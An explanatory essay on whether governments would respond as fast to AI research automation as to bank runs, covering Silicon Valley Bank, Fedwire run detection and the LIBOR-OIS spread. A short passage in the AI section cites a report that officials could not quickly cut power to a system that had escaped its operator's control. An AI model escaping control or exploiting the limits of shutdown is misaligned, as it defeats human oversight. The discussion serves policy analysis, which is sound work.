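# Crisis signals in banking and in AI research automation, and whether missing market signals would slow an emergency response

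## What bank rescues and AI research automation are

A bank rescue is emergency public action to keep banks or financial markets working, usually through loans, guarantees or new capital. AI research automation means AI systems doing work in AI research and development that people used to do. The two have little in common, except that both can force officials to decide whether to step in before they know how bad a problem is. The problem may be building inside private companies, and it could spread fast. Governments have several times made that decision within days for banks. How quickly they would make it for AI depends partly on what signs of trouble they could see.

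### How a bank works and how it fails

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years, which economists call maturity transformation. According to an IMF explainer, this works because most depositors do not need their money at any given moment. The bank keeps a small reserve for daily withdrawals and earns most of its income from the difference between what borrowers pay it and what it pays depositors. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Banking* describes the main weakness of this arrangement, which is that the bank cannot make borrowers repay early when depositors want their money back.

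A bank can get into two kinds of trouble. It can run out of cash, when withdrawals exceed the money on hand, even if its loans are good. Or it can be insolvent, when everything it owns is worth less than what it owes. A cash shortage can turn into insolvency because loans are hard to sell quickly at full value. The course notes *Liquidity Creation*, following the economist Douglas Diamond, define an asset as illiquid if selling it early brings in less than its future payments are worth today.

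Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and owes its depositors $92 million. It is solvent because its assets exceed its debts by $8 million. If depositors withdraw $30 million, the bank pays out its cash and must sell loans to raise the other $20 million. Suppose buyers will pay only 80 cents on the dollar for loans sold at short notice, so the bank has to sell $25 million worth. It stays solvent, with $65 million in loans against $62 million in deposits. If depositors instead withdraw $50 million, the bank must sell $50 million of loans to raise the missing $40 million. That leaves $40 million in loans against $42 million in deposits, so the bank is insolvent even though no borrower has missed a payment.

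Depositors who withdraw early are paid in full, and the bank's losses fall on those who stay. Even a depositor who only suspects that others are about to withdraw therefore has a good reason to withdraw first. When many depositors, or a few very large ones, reason this way, the result is a bank run.

Deposit insurance removes that reason for most people. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency funded by bank premiums, covers each depositor for up to $250,000 at each bank. According to the FDIC, no depositor has ever lost insured money to a bank failure. *Deposit Insurance Expansion* (2025), a paper from the Financial Services Forum, a trade group, argues against raising the limit and cites an FDIC figure that the current limit already fully covers more than 99% of accounts.

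Neely (2026), in *Banking Analytics*, put the uninsured share of deposits at US commercial banks at 43.3% by dollar value in the last quarter of 2025. That is much higher than the uninsured share of accounts because a small number of accounts hold a great deal of money. Their owners are typically businesses, nonprofits and rich individuals, and a company that keeps its payroll at one bank can easily exceed $250,000. These depositors cannot know in advance how much they would lose if their bank failed. Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work?* (2023) describes two banks that failed in 2008. Uninsured depositors got all their money back at Washington Mutual, which JPMorgan Chase bought, but only half at IndyMac.

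Deposit insurance also does not cover money that banks borrow on financial markets, or loans to firms such as Lehman Brothers, which borrowed for short periods and lent for long ones but were not ordinary banks.

### What a rescue consists of

If a bank is only short of cash, a central bank can solve the problem by lending against loans that the bank cannot sell quickly. An insolvent bank needs new capital, meaning money it does not have to pay back on demand, to make up the shortfall. If the government guarantees all deposits, no depositor gains by withdrawing first. During a run it can be hard to tell which remedy fits, because the value of the bank's loans depends on how fast it has to sell them.

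Most bank failures involve no rescue. The FDIC either sells the bank to a willing buyer or pays off the insured depositors and liquidates the rest. Since 1991 the law has required it to pick whichever method costs its insurance fund least, with a "systemic risk exception". If the normal procedure would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, can lift the $250,000 ceiling on deposit insurance, provided that two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors agree. Brookings notes that officials first used this power in the 2008 crisis. They used it again in March 2023, after the run on Silicon Valley Bank, to cover every deposit there and at Signature Bank. Neither bank survived, but the guarantee protected their depositors and any other bank whose customers were watching.

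A government can also order everything to stop. About 40% of US banks disappeared between 1929 and 1933. Shortly after taking office in 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed all the banks and promised that none would reopen until the government had inspected it and was confident in its condition. The government then introduced deposit insurance.

The essay *Are banks obsolete?* argues that banks are inherently unstable because they combine long loans with deposits payable on demand, so governments regularly have to bail them out. That may be a good argument for redesigning banks, but it also means that financial authorities have had a lot of practice at rescuing them.

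### AI research automation and the feedback loop

Work at an AI company falls roughly into engineering and science. Engineers write code, keep experiments running and fix what breaks, while scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) used this division in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, and found AI most useful for engineering.

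By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. It traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. People still choose most of the problems to work on.

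AI research differs from other kinds of work in that its product can do more of the same work. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The loop in which one AI system helps to build a better one, which helps to build the next, is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include loops that only raise the speed of progress by some multiple, or that soon fizzle out. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Ord's broader sense is more useful for thinking about warning signs because it does not assume the alarming outcome.

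*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Software improvements matter most because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The paper calculates that once AI systems do expert-level research at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies employ now.

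A bigger workforce may not speed up progress, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. The paper uses r, the returns to research effort, to describe whether gains in research capacity outpace this growing difficulty. If r is below 1, they don't, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round uses up, so progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

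Several things could get in the way. Experiments need computing power, and if they need proportionally more of it as models grow, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more. Some tasks may resist automation, and those would then limit the speed of research. Anthropic has already found that human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. The estimates of r also rest on little data and simplified models. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

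Researchers in the field also disagree. *When AI Builds AI* reports no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes them as divided over timelines, risks and whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all. Some acceleration seems to be under way, since the nonprofit evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

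### Why governments might not keep up

Laws, elections and inspections move at human speed, and five weeks is a short time for a legislature. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and conclude that governments would have to prepare their measures beforehand. Speed is also a problem where defences depend on the physical world. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

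The other worry is that outsiders may not see progress as it happens, because companies often use new models internally before they release them. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research speeds up enormously in secret, with few effects that outsiders could notice until the resulting systems start operating in the world. They also suggest that governments may have more time to act, because AI that excels at AI research may still need a lot of data, or slow trial and error, to become good at anything else.

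An emergency response to AI would be government action within days or weeks. Officials might order a company to halt a training run, restrict a model, or take control of who has access to it. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of pausing particular research workloads in data centers. The bluntest option is to cut the electricity, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not do this quickly and legally, even if they knew that a system had escaped its operator's control. They would first have to find the hardware, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centers running after the grid connection failed.

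The US government is still working out how it would respond to AI incidents. A federal task force on advanced AI has 120 days to make recommendations, reportedly including on this question, according to Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*.

### Signals and triggers

A signal is an observation that gives decision-makers information about a danger. Five properties help explain why some signals lead decision-makers to act while many do not.

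- A timely signal comes while people can still do something about the danger. A smoke alarm that sounds when the pan starts smoking is timely.
- A shared signal reaches everyone who has to act, and each of them knows that the others have it too. Players stop at the referee's whistle because they all heard it.
- Some signals are hard to dispute, even for people who would much rather not act. A driver can argue for weeks about an odd noise from the engine, but not about a flat tyre.
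- A signal is tied to the harm when it is part of the damage or its direct cause. Water dripping through the ceiling is already ruining the ceiling.
- A signal is tied to a deadline if it makes plain when acting will be too late. A departure board does this for anyone running for a train.

These properties come in degrees, and a signal can have one without another. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is still timely, but people in the house soon learn to ignore it.

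A trigger is a signal that sets off a decision, either in practice, as the run on Silicon Valley Bank did, or because a rule requires it. An early-warning indicator is a measure meant to show danger building up well before a crisis. High blood pressure is an early-warning indicator of a heart attack, while chest pain is a trigger because it makes people call an ambulance. In banking, the share of uninsured deposits can serve as an early-warning indicator, since it gives a rough idea of how much money depositors have reason to withdraw in a run. By Neely's figures, it reached a 20-year peak of 47.4% in late 2021, but a ratio like that does not oblige anyone to act.

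A rule can turn an early-warning indicator into a trigger by setting in advance what happens when it reaches a given level. This requires a measure that people can agree on. Anthropic has an "early warning threshold" for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it by July 15, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A threshold makes a poor trigger if it is unclear whether it has been crossed. Anthropic accepts in an essay that a credible pause in AI development would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Emergency shutdown proposals from California and Congress in November 2026 left their triggers undefined, according to the trade blog post Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

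AI acceleration means faster growth in AI capabilities, caused at least partly by AI research automation. Financial rescues followed signals that had most of the five properties, but AI acceleration seems to produce signals with none of them. Would governments therefore react later to an AI emergency than they have to bank runs?

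## Deposit outflows as a crisis signal

Money leaving a bank is the most direct sign that the bank is in trouble, because each withdrawal also does some of the damage.

### How expecting a run can cause one

In 1983 Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of bank runs that economists still use as a starting point. A small version has 100 depositors with $1 each. Their bank keeps $20 in cash and lends out $80. If the bank holds the loans for a year, borrowers pay back $88. If it has to sell all the loans at once, it gets $56, or 70 cents on the dollar.

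Suppose that in a normal year 20 depositors need their money early. The bank pays them out of its cash, and the other 80 share the $88, which comes to $1.10 each. From the 21st withdrawal on, the bank has to sell $1.43 of loans for every $1 it pays out. After 76 withdrawals it has no cash or loans left, so the last 24 depositors get nothing.

| Early withdrawals | Loans the bank must sell | Left for each depositor who waits |
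|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | $1.10 |
| 34 | A quarter | $1.00 |
| 48 | Half | $0.85 |
| 76 | All | Nothing |

A depositor does better to wait if they expect fewer than 34 withdrawals, and to withdraw now if they expect more. If everybody withdraws, a depositor with a random place in the queue has a 76% chance of getting their dollar back, while one who waits has no chance. The same bank, with the same borrowers, can operate normally or fail in an afternoon, depending on how many withdrawals its depositors expect.

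An outflow is evidence that depositors distrust the bank, but it also forces the bank to sell loans at a loss. Officials have to find cash for the bank even if they think the depositors are wrong.

The model describes the history of bank failures less well. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) found that runs typically brought down only banks whose finances were already poor. Strong banks survived by demonstrating their strength, getting help from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals. So a run is very good evidence that a bank needs cash, but weaker evidence that it is insolvent.

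### Silicon Valley Bank, March 8 to 10, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life science companies and their investors. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured.

On Wednesday, March 8, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. In *Bank Oversight*, his Senate testimony as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Barr (2023) called it ironic that these overdue measures to make the bank safer set off the run. Depositors took the announcement as a sign of distress and disliked what they then saw on the balance sheet.

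California's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI), learned of the securities sale from the press release. Its commissioner submitted the department's own review to the Senate (Hewlett (2023), in *Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett*). According to that review, such sales were standard practice and examiners would probably not have objected if they had known beforehand.

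On Thursday morning SVB told its supervisors that deposits were stable. Barr heard about the outflows late that afternoon and knew by the evening that it was a run, according to the Reuters chronology *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors* (Saphir, 2023). Within about eight hours, customers had asked to withdraw roughly $42 billion, or 25% of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. The bank paid out some $36 billion, and the other $6 billion was still in the queue when it closed. Government Technology, citing the California review, reported that SVB had enough liquidity to pay out $16 billion in a single day, but customers requested more than two and a half times that amount.

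SVB tried to borrow against its securities, but it first had to move them to the lender. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* reports that the Federal Reserve needed a test trade before the transfer, which took time, and did not extend its 4 p.m. Pacific deadline. SVB ended Thursday with a cash balance of minus $958 million. Its managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, about 60% of the deposits it had held on Thursday morning. Thursday's withdrawals and those expected on Friday totaled roughly 85% of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

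DFPI closed the bank at 8:39 a.m. Pacific time on Friday, two days before the government guaranteed all of its deposits. Officials had hardly any choice about when to act, because the bank had no cash and $100 billion of withdrawal requests were due that day.

Regulators disagreed about how healthy SVB had been. In its closure order, California DFPI (2023) described the bank as "in sound financial condition" before March 9. The Federal Reserve's review found a long build-up of weakness. The review is more convincing, because SVB had repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a cash shortage. But the disagreement did not affect the decision to close the bank on Friday morning, because nobody could dispute the $958 million shortfall.

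### Faster than earlier runs

Continental Illinois in 1984 and Washington Mutual in 2008 had two of the worst earlier runs at large US banks. The figures below come from the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), except the daily averages, which are calculated from them.

| Bank | Run began | Total outflow | Duration | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
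| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 30% | 10 days | 3% |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 10.1% | 16 days | 0.6% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 25%, with another 62% expected the next day | 1 day | 25% |

Continental lost a larger share of its funding than SVB did on Thursday, March 9, but over ten days rather than one. On its worst day, Washington Mutual lost $2.8 billion, a fifteenth of what SVB's customers asked to withdraw on March 9. In 2008, regulators treated a loss of about 2% of deposits in a day as a stress scenario, which would have been a little over $3 billion for a bank of SVB's size.

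DFPI blamed digital banking and social media for the speed of the run. The St. Louis Fed essay is sceptical about the role of digital banking, because large companies could already move money electronically by the late 1970s. Continental's customers did so, and an official at the time described a "lightning fast" run by wire. Smartphones and online banking may have saved smaller depositors a few hours, or a day or two, but they can't explain the drop from a ten-day run to a one-day run.

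The essay puts more weight on who the depositors were. Many of SVB's customers kept in touch with each other during the run and shared the same venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to withdraw. Continental's depositors were also large companies, but they came from many different industries. This difference seems the better explanation, since large companies withdrew most of the money in all of these runs. Social media still matters in this account because it helped people who already knew each other reach the same decision on the same day.

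Faster deposit outflows leave officials less time to prepare. Regulators could spend a week looking for a buyer at the pace of Washington Mutual's run, but they had only one night at the pace of SVB's.

### Twenty-two runs and two failures

SVB was not the only bank losing deposits. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) looked for runs across the US banking system in the same few days. Depositors who withdraw a large sum must usually send it to another bank, and much of this money moves through Fedwire, a Federal Reserve payment system. The three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Richmond and could use Fedwire's confidential records. Each record shows the time and amount of a payment and the sending and receiving banks, but not the customer who made it.

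A large outflow is not always a run, because payments vary a lot from day to day. The economists therefore compared each bank with its own past. They took the net amount *n* that a bank received on a given day and calculated

z = (n − μ) / σ

where μ is the bank's average daily net flow over the year to the end of February 2023, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much that flow usually varies. They counted a run if z fell below −5 on any business day from March 9 to March 14. Take a bank whose payments in and out normally balance, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Losing $60 million in a day would be unusual for that bank, but only a loss of more than $100 million would count as a run. In the year before, fewer than 0.2% of daily observations were that extreme.

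To limit false positives, the economists included only the 663 banks that sent at least 30 payments a day on average, since the figures for quieter banks are erratic, and dropped any bank that had already crossed the −5 line in the previous year. They also ignored payments to and from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders to banks, because an emergency loan coming in could hide the deposits going out.

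Cipriani and colleagues found runs at 22 banks. *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (2024), their summary for the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, lists five on Friday, March 10, and 19 on Monday, March 13, with two banks in both groups. Those two days account for all 22 banks, so the list seems to omit SVB, whose run came on Thursday. Only SVB and Signature Bank failed in those days. A June 2026 revision of the study kept the count at 22 and added that some of the money had left the banking system altogether.

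A few large depositors caused most of the outflows. On the days of their runs, the banks sent out about three times as many dollars as normal but only about 20% more payments. At Signature Bank, 1,600 withdrawals averaged $11.6 million each. Activity in the system that handles payrolls and household transfers was almost normal.

Most of the banks survived by borrowing, mainly from the Federal Home Loan Banks. A smaller number also borrowed from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for short-term loans to banks. Many banks borrowed more than they had lost in deposits, so three-quarters of the run banks for which weekly figures exist had more cash on March 15 than a week before. Anyone looking only at their cash would have thought these banks were doing well.

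The other banks did not fail, but their runs were not false alarms, because depositors withdrew their money and the banks needed emergency loans to replace it. Still, a run is weak evidence of whether a bank will fail unless one also knows how much the bank can borrow, and how quickly. SVB had securities to borrow against but could not move them in time.

Officials could not have reliably identified these banks beforehand from their balance sheets. On average, the run banks had less capital, less cash and more uninsured deposits than the rest, with uninsured deposits at 49% of the total against 39%. However, many banks with equally weak figures had no run. A statistical model using more than a dozen characteristics gave the run banks an average run probability of only 10.9%, compared with 3.3% for the others. Outflows identified the run banks only once depositors were leaving, which makes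 them a coincident indicator, a measure that moves when the crisis is already under way.

### Share prices as a run detector

Outsiders cannot see Fedwire records, so researchers have often used share prices to infer which banks were losing deposits. Cipriani and colleagues could check how well this works. Between Thursday, March 9, and Tuesday, March 14, the shares of 30 banks fell by more than 20%, and nine of those banks had runs. Their main comparison covers 238 listed and 386 unlisted banks.

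| | Run | No run |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, shares fell more than 20% | 9 | 21 |
| Listed, shares did not fall that far | 9 | 199 |
| Not listed | 4 | 382 |

An official who treated a 20% fall in a bank's share price as proof of a run would have had 21 false alarms out of 30. The same official would have missed 13 of the 22 runs. Nine of those were at listed banks whose shares fell by less than 20%, and the other four were at banks with no share price, so no cut-off could have caught them. A lower cut-off might catch more of the runs at listed banks, but with more false alarms.

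Share prices still gave some indication of which banks had runs. Runs occurred at 30% of the listed banks whose shares fell more than 20%, compared with about 7.6% of all the listed banks. A fall that large would help an official decide which banks to telephone first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which ones to rescue, because most of the banks whose shares fell that far had no run.

Share prices and outflows were also related only during the crisis. During the first three days of the run period, differences in share returns accounted for 23% to 42% of the differences in payment flows. The relationship disappeared on March 14, when prices recovered but money continued to leave.

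Share prices may even have helped cause some of the runs. Only 1.0% of the unlisted banks had a run, and the gap between listed and unlisted banks hardly shrank when the economists accounted for differences in size and finances. One explanation they suggest is that public information helps depositors coordinate. In the bank with 100 depositors, a falling share price would leave the bank's cash unchanged, but all the depositors could see it and would know that the others could too. That might be enough to make them expect more than 34 withdrawals. News coverage or the fuller public accounts of listed companies could have had the same effect, and the study does not separate these possibilities.

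### Who sees the outflows, and when

The bank itself is in the best position to see a run start. During the run on Continental Illinois, the lobby stayed calm while employees in the wire room watched the withdrawal orders arrive. But even a bank's latest report can be out of date within hours, as SVB's was after it reported stable deposits on Thursday morning.

Banks that receive the money can also work out where it came from. In March 2023, a lot of it went to banks with more than $250 billion in assets. On the following Monday, these banks sent about 30% less money than usual to the banks with runs, though their total payments did not fall. Cipriani and colleagues think the large banks had noticed which banks their new deposits came from and were being cautious.

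The Federal Reserve records every Fedwire payment as it happens, but someone has to examine the records to detect a run. Barr learned of SVB's outflows on Thursday afternoon, hours after they had begun, and DFPI heard from the bank the same day. The Fedwire study came out more than a year later, but its basic calculation needs only a bank's past payments and the current day's total, so a central bank could in principle repeat it every evening.

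Some of SVB's customers may have known about the run before its supervisors did, because they discussed it in private messages and on social media. But they could not see total withdrawals. The rest of the public had to wait for official figures, which are a poor way to follow a run that lasts two or three days.

Each week, the Federal Reserve collects Wednesday balance sheets from a sample of banks and uses them to publish totals for the banking system. The runs of March 9, 10 and 13 fell between the reports for March 8 and March 15, so even the confidential reports from individual banks showed their balance sheets only before and after the runs. Deposits that moved from one bank to another within the sample would cancel out in the published total.

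Figures for individual banks become public in their quarterly filings. The last filings before the runs gave figures for December 31, 2022, and the next gave figures for March 31, 2023. By the end of June, the average surviving run bank had recovered its lost deposits relative to other banks, although it had to pay higher interest to do so. An outsider who looked only at deposit levels in June might not have noticed the runs.

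One public number, borrowing from the discount window, rose from $4.6 billion on March 9 to $152.9 billion on March 15, according to the Richmond Fed. The Federal Reserve published the new total on March 16, four days after the government announced its guarantee. By then the runs had largely stopped.

Regulators normally keep supervisory findings confidential to protect financial markets, according to Hewlett's review. A daily public ranking of banks by deposits lost, for example, would give customers of the banks near the top a strong reason to withdraw their money. Secrecy may therefore prevent some runs, but it also means that outsiders must rely on officials to tell them how bad a run is.

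Deposit flows are hard to dispute for the people who can see them, but they are not public. In 2008, supervisors feared that Citibank was about to lose 2% of its deposits a day, and noted that a loss of 7.2% would use up its available cash. At that rate, the bank would have run out of cash in less than four days. The details of that run were still secret fifteen years later.

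## Interbank spreads and share prices as crisis signals

Banks and central banks can see deposit outflows, but anyone can look up a market price. During the 2008 financial crisis, one of the prices officials watched most closely was the interest rate banks charged each other for three-month loans.

### The LIBOR-OIS spread

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of what banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral. Each morning, 16 large banks submitted the rate at which they thought they could borrow dollars just before 11 a.m. in London. Dollar LIBOR was the average of the middle eight submissions.

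LIBOR is hard to interpret on its own because it also rises when lenders expect the central bank to raise interest rates. Analysts remove that effect by subtracting the overnight indexed swap (OIS) rate. In a three-month OIS, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays the average overnight rate over those months, so the fixed rate reflects what traders expect the overnight rate to average. It includes almost nothing for the risk of default, because the parties don't lend each other money and only settle the difference at the end. *The LIBOR-OIS Spread as a Summary Indicator* (Sengupta and Tam, 2008) gives an example in which the fixed rate is 2%, the overnight rate averages 1.91%, and one party owes the other $2,250 on a $10 million contract.

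If LIBOR is 2.10% in the same example, the spread is

2.10% − 2.00% = 0.10 percentage points, or 10 basis points

The spread is the extra interest a bank pays to borrow for three months at once instead of one night at a time. On a three-month loan of $10 million, a spread of 10 basis points adds $2,500 in interest. The October 2008 spread of 365 basis points would have added about $91,000.

The spread stayed between 7 and 20 basis points from 2002 until the beginning of August 2007, according to the Federal Reserve Bulletin's *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2008* (2009). Of the figures below, the one for January 2008 comes from McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang's *The Effect of the Term Auction Facility* (2008) and the rest from Sengupta and Tam.

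| Date | Spread (basis points) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2007 | About 10 | Normal lending |
| September 14, 2007 | 85 | Bank of England announces emergency funding for Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender |
| December 6, 2007 | 108 | Large investment banks announce heavy losses |
| January 16, 2008 | 29 | Federal Reserve has begun auctioning loans to banks |
| March 17, 2008 | 83 | Bear Stearns, a US investment bank, collapses |
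| October 10, 2008 | 365 | Less than four weeks after Lehman Brothers failed |

The spread first jumped on Thursday, August 9, 2007. *A Black Swan in the Money Market* (Taylor and Williams, 2009) describes how the New York Fed added cash to the market and brought the overnight rate down on Friday, while rates on longer loans kept rising. Officials could see that their usual tool, the overnight rate, no longer controlled what banks paid for three-month money. The spread reached its first peak on September 7, a week before the Northern Rock announcement. It showed that lenders had become wary of banks in general, but it did not single out Northern Rock, which was not one of the 16 banks.

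By December, the trouble had lasted four months, even though the Federal Reserve had made its emergency loans cheaper. On December 12, it announced a new kind of lending. In March 2008, the spread rose by 19 basis points in one trading day. Officials already knew about Bear Stearns, but they learned from the spread how far the fear extended to other banks. In October, the spread was more than three times its previous record, and several governments began putting capital into banks and guaranteeing their debts.

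In the year from August 9, 2007, the interbank spread averaged 67 basis points. Over the previous six years it had averaged 11, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the rise was obvious without a statistical model. The spread was also linked to the harm to borrowers, because LIBOR helped set the interest on many home mortgages and company loans. But it could stay at 70 basis points for months, and nobody could tell from it when a bank would fail.

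### Fear of default or shortage of cash

Working out why the spread had risen was much harder. A bank might charge more for a loan because it fears the borrower will fail. It might also charge more to a borrower it trusts, because it wants to keep its cash in case its own depositors or creditors ask for their money.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If banks are hoarding cash, the central bank can help by lending to them and promising to continue. If lenders fear default, central bank loans do little to reassure them, and the borrowers need new capital or a guarantee.

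The Federal Reserve's new lending program, the Term Auction Facility (TAF), was designed to relieve a cash shortage. It auctioned loans, typically for 28 days, to banks in sound financial condition. The first two auctions offered $20 billion each. Economists later tested whether the program had lowered the spread.

Taylor and Williams thought fear of default was the main cause. They tested whether the daily level of the spread from January 2007 to August 2008 moved with default risk or with the auctions. One of their measures of default risk was the price of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a company's failure to repay its debts. When this insurance cost one percentage point more for the LIBOR banks, the spread was typically 0.56 percentage points higher. Two other measures of default risk also moved with the spread. Across 18 versions of the test, the estimated effect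 of the auctions was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and only one version showed a clear fall in the spread.

They also made a good argument based on certificates of deposit, which banks sell to borrow money. Many of the buyers are individuals and companies that are not banks. These buyers had no withdrawals to prepare for, so hoarding by banks does not easily explain why the rates they received rose along with LIBOR.

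McAndrews and colleagues argued that Taylor and Williams's method would miss a lasting effect. Suppose an auction lowers the spread from 80 basis points to 78, and it stays there. The spread is the same on the auction day as on every day afterwards, so the auction day does not stand out in the level of the spread. It does stand out in the daily change, which is −2 basis points on that day and zero afterwards.

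They therefore used daily changes in the spread from January 2007 to April 2008 and accounted for changes in the cost of default insurance. The spread fell by about 2 basis points more on days with TAF news or operations than on other days. Announcements lowered it by about 6 basis points, and routine steps, such as holding an auction, lowered it by little more than 1. The spread did not rebound the next day.

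In a 2017 revision, they also tested both methods on 100,000 simulated data sets in which a single TAF event permanently lowered the spread by 2 basis points. The method of Taylor and Williams detected the effect 5% of the time, about what chance would produce. Their own method estimated the size correctly on average but detected the effect only 10% of the time. Their case therefore depends on combining the 29 days with TAF news or activity.

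Taylor and Williams had already tried an earlier version of the daily-change test. They reproduced the effect of announcements on LIBOR, but the effect disappeared when they used rates on certificates of deposit or on comparable loans between banks in the United States.

McAndrews and colleagues have the better method, because the Federal Reserve wanted a lasting fall in the spread, which a comparison of levels is likely to miss. But the objection about other interest rates is serious. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, since McAndrews and colleagues accept that default risk was part of the spread. Most plausibly, lenders were both afraid of defaults and short of cash, and the auctions somewhat eased the shortage.

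In October 2008, governments treated both causes at once. The Federal Reserve expanded the TAF auctions and planned to make up to $900 billion available by the end of the year, while the US and other governments recapitalized banks and insured their debts. In 2017, seven years after the TAF ended, economists were still arguing about its effect. Officials could tell from the spread that they had to act, but not which measures to take.

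### How banks distorted LIBOR

A column on the economics website VoxEU raised a problem for the default explanation. If lenders were worried about particular banks, the weaker banks should have paid noticeably more, yet the submissions of the 16 LIBOR banks differed by only about 10 basis points. One reason is that some banks deliberately kept their submissions close to everyone else's.

LIBOR was based on what each bank said it would have to pay to borrow, not on actual loans. *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies* (2020) points out that this was an advantage in a crisis, because in principle a bank's report was informative even on days when it borrowed nothing. But when lending for longer than overnight nearly stopped in late 2007, there were few real transactions to check these reports against.

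The British Bankers' Association, which ran LIBOR, published each bank's submission immediately to encourage honesty. According to an IMF explainer, this may have had the opposite effect in the crisis, because a bank that admitted to paying more than its rivals looked as if it was in trouble.

Barclays is the best-documented case. On September 3, 2007, a Bloomberg article pointed out that its LIBOR submissions were the highest of all and asked what was wrong at the bank. In its *Final Notice* (2012), the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million. According to the notice, senior managers worried about the publicity after the article, and less senior managers told the employees responsible for LIBOR not to stand out.

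On November 29, 2007, for example, Barclays could see one-month dollars offered at 5.60%. The employee responsible wanted to submit 5.50%, but managers overruled him because that would have been 20 basis points above the next bank's submission. Barclays submitted 5.30%.

The instruction became stricter on Monday, March 17, 2008, after the sale of Bear Stearns, which made Barclays' submissions less reliable in the week when an accurate measure of banks' borrowing costs would have been most useful. Barclays cut its one-month submission by 23 basis points from the previous trading day, its six-month submission by 33 and its twelve-month submission by 46. Some of the drop may have been genuine, because the Federal Reserve was about to cut interest rates. But Barclays also moved from near the top of the panel to the middle. Only one bank submitted a higher one-month rate on Friday, and eight did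 on Monday.

One bank could not distort the LIBOR average much. Barclays' three-month submissions were among the four highest, or tied with them, on 89% of days between September 2007 and December 2008. The calculation normally discarded submissions that high, so it made little difference if they were somewhat too low. The published rate would be badly wrong only if several banks understated their borrowing costs, and Barclays employees believed that other banks were understating theirs even more than Barclays was. The FSA later took action against UBS and Royal Bank of Scotland as well for failures in their LIBOR submissions.

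Jermann's *Interest Received by Banks During the Financial Crisis* cites a 2018 comparison by Kuo, Skeie and Vickery, which found that LIBOR broadly followed other measures of banks' borrowing costs from 2007 to 2009, except in the two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, when it was 20 to 30 basis points too low. An error of that size could not hide a crisis in which the spread reached 365 basis points. The error matters more for the argument about the TAF, where the effects in question were between 1 and 6 basis points. McAndrews and colleagues reply that steady under-reporting cancels out in daily changes, which is true, but Barclays' under-reporting was not steady.

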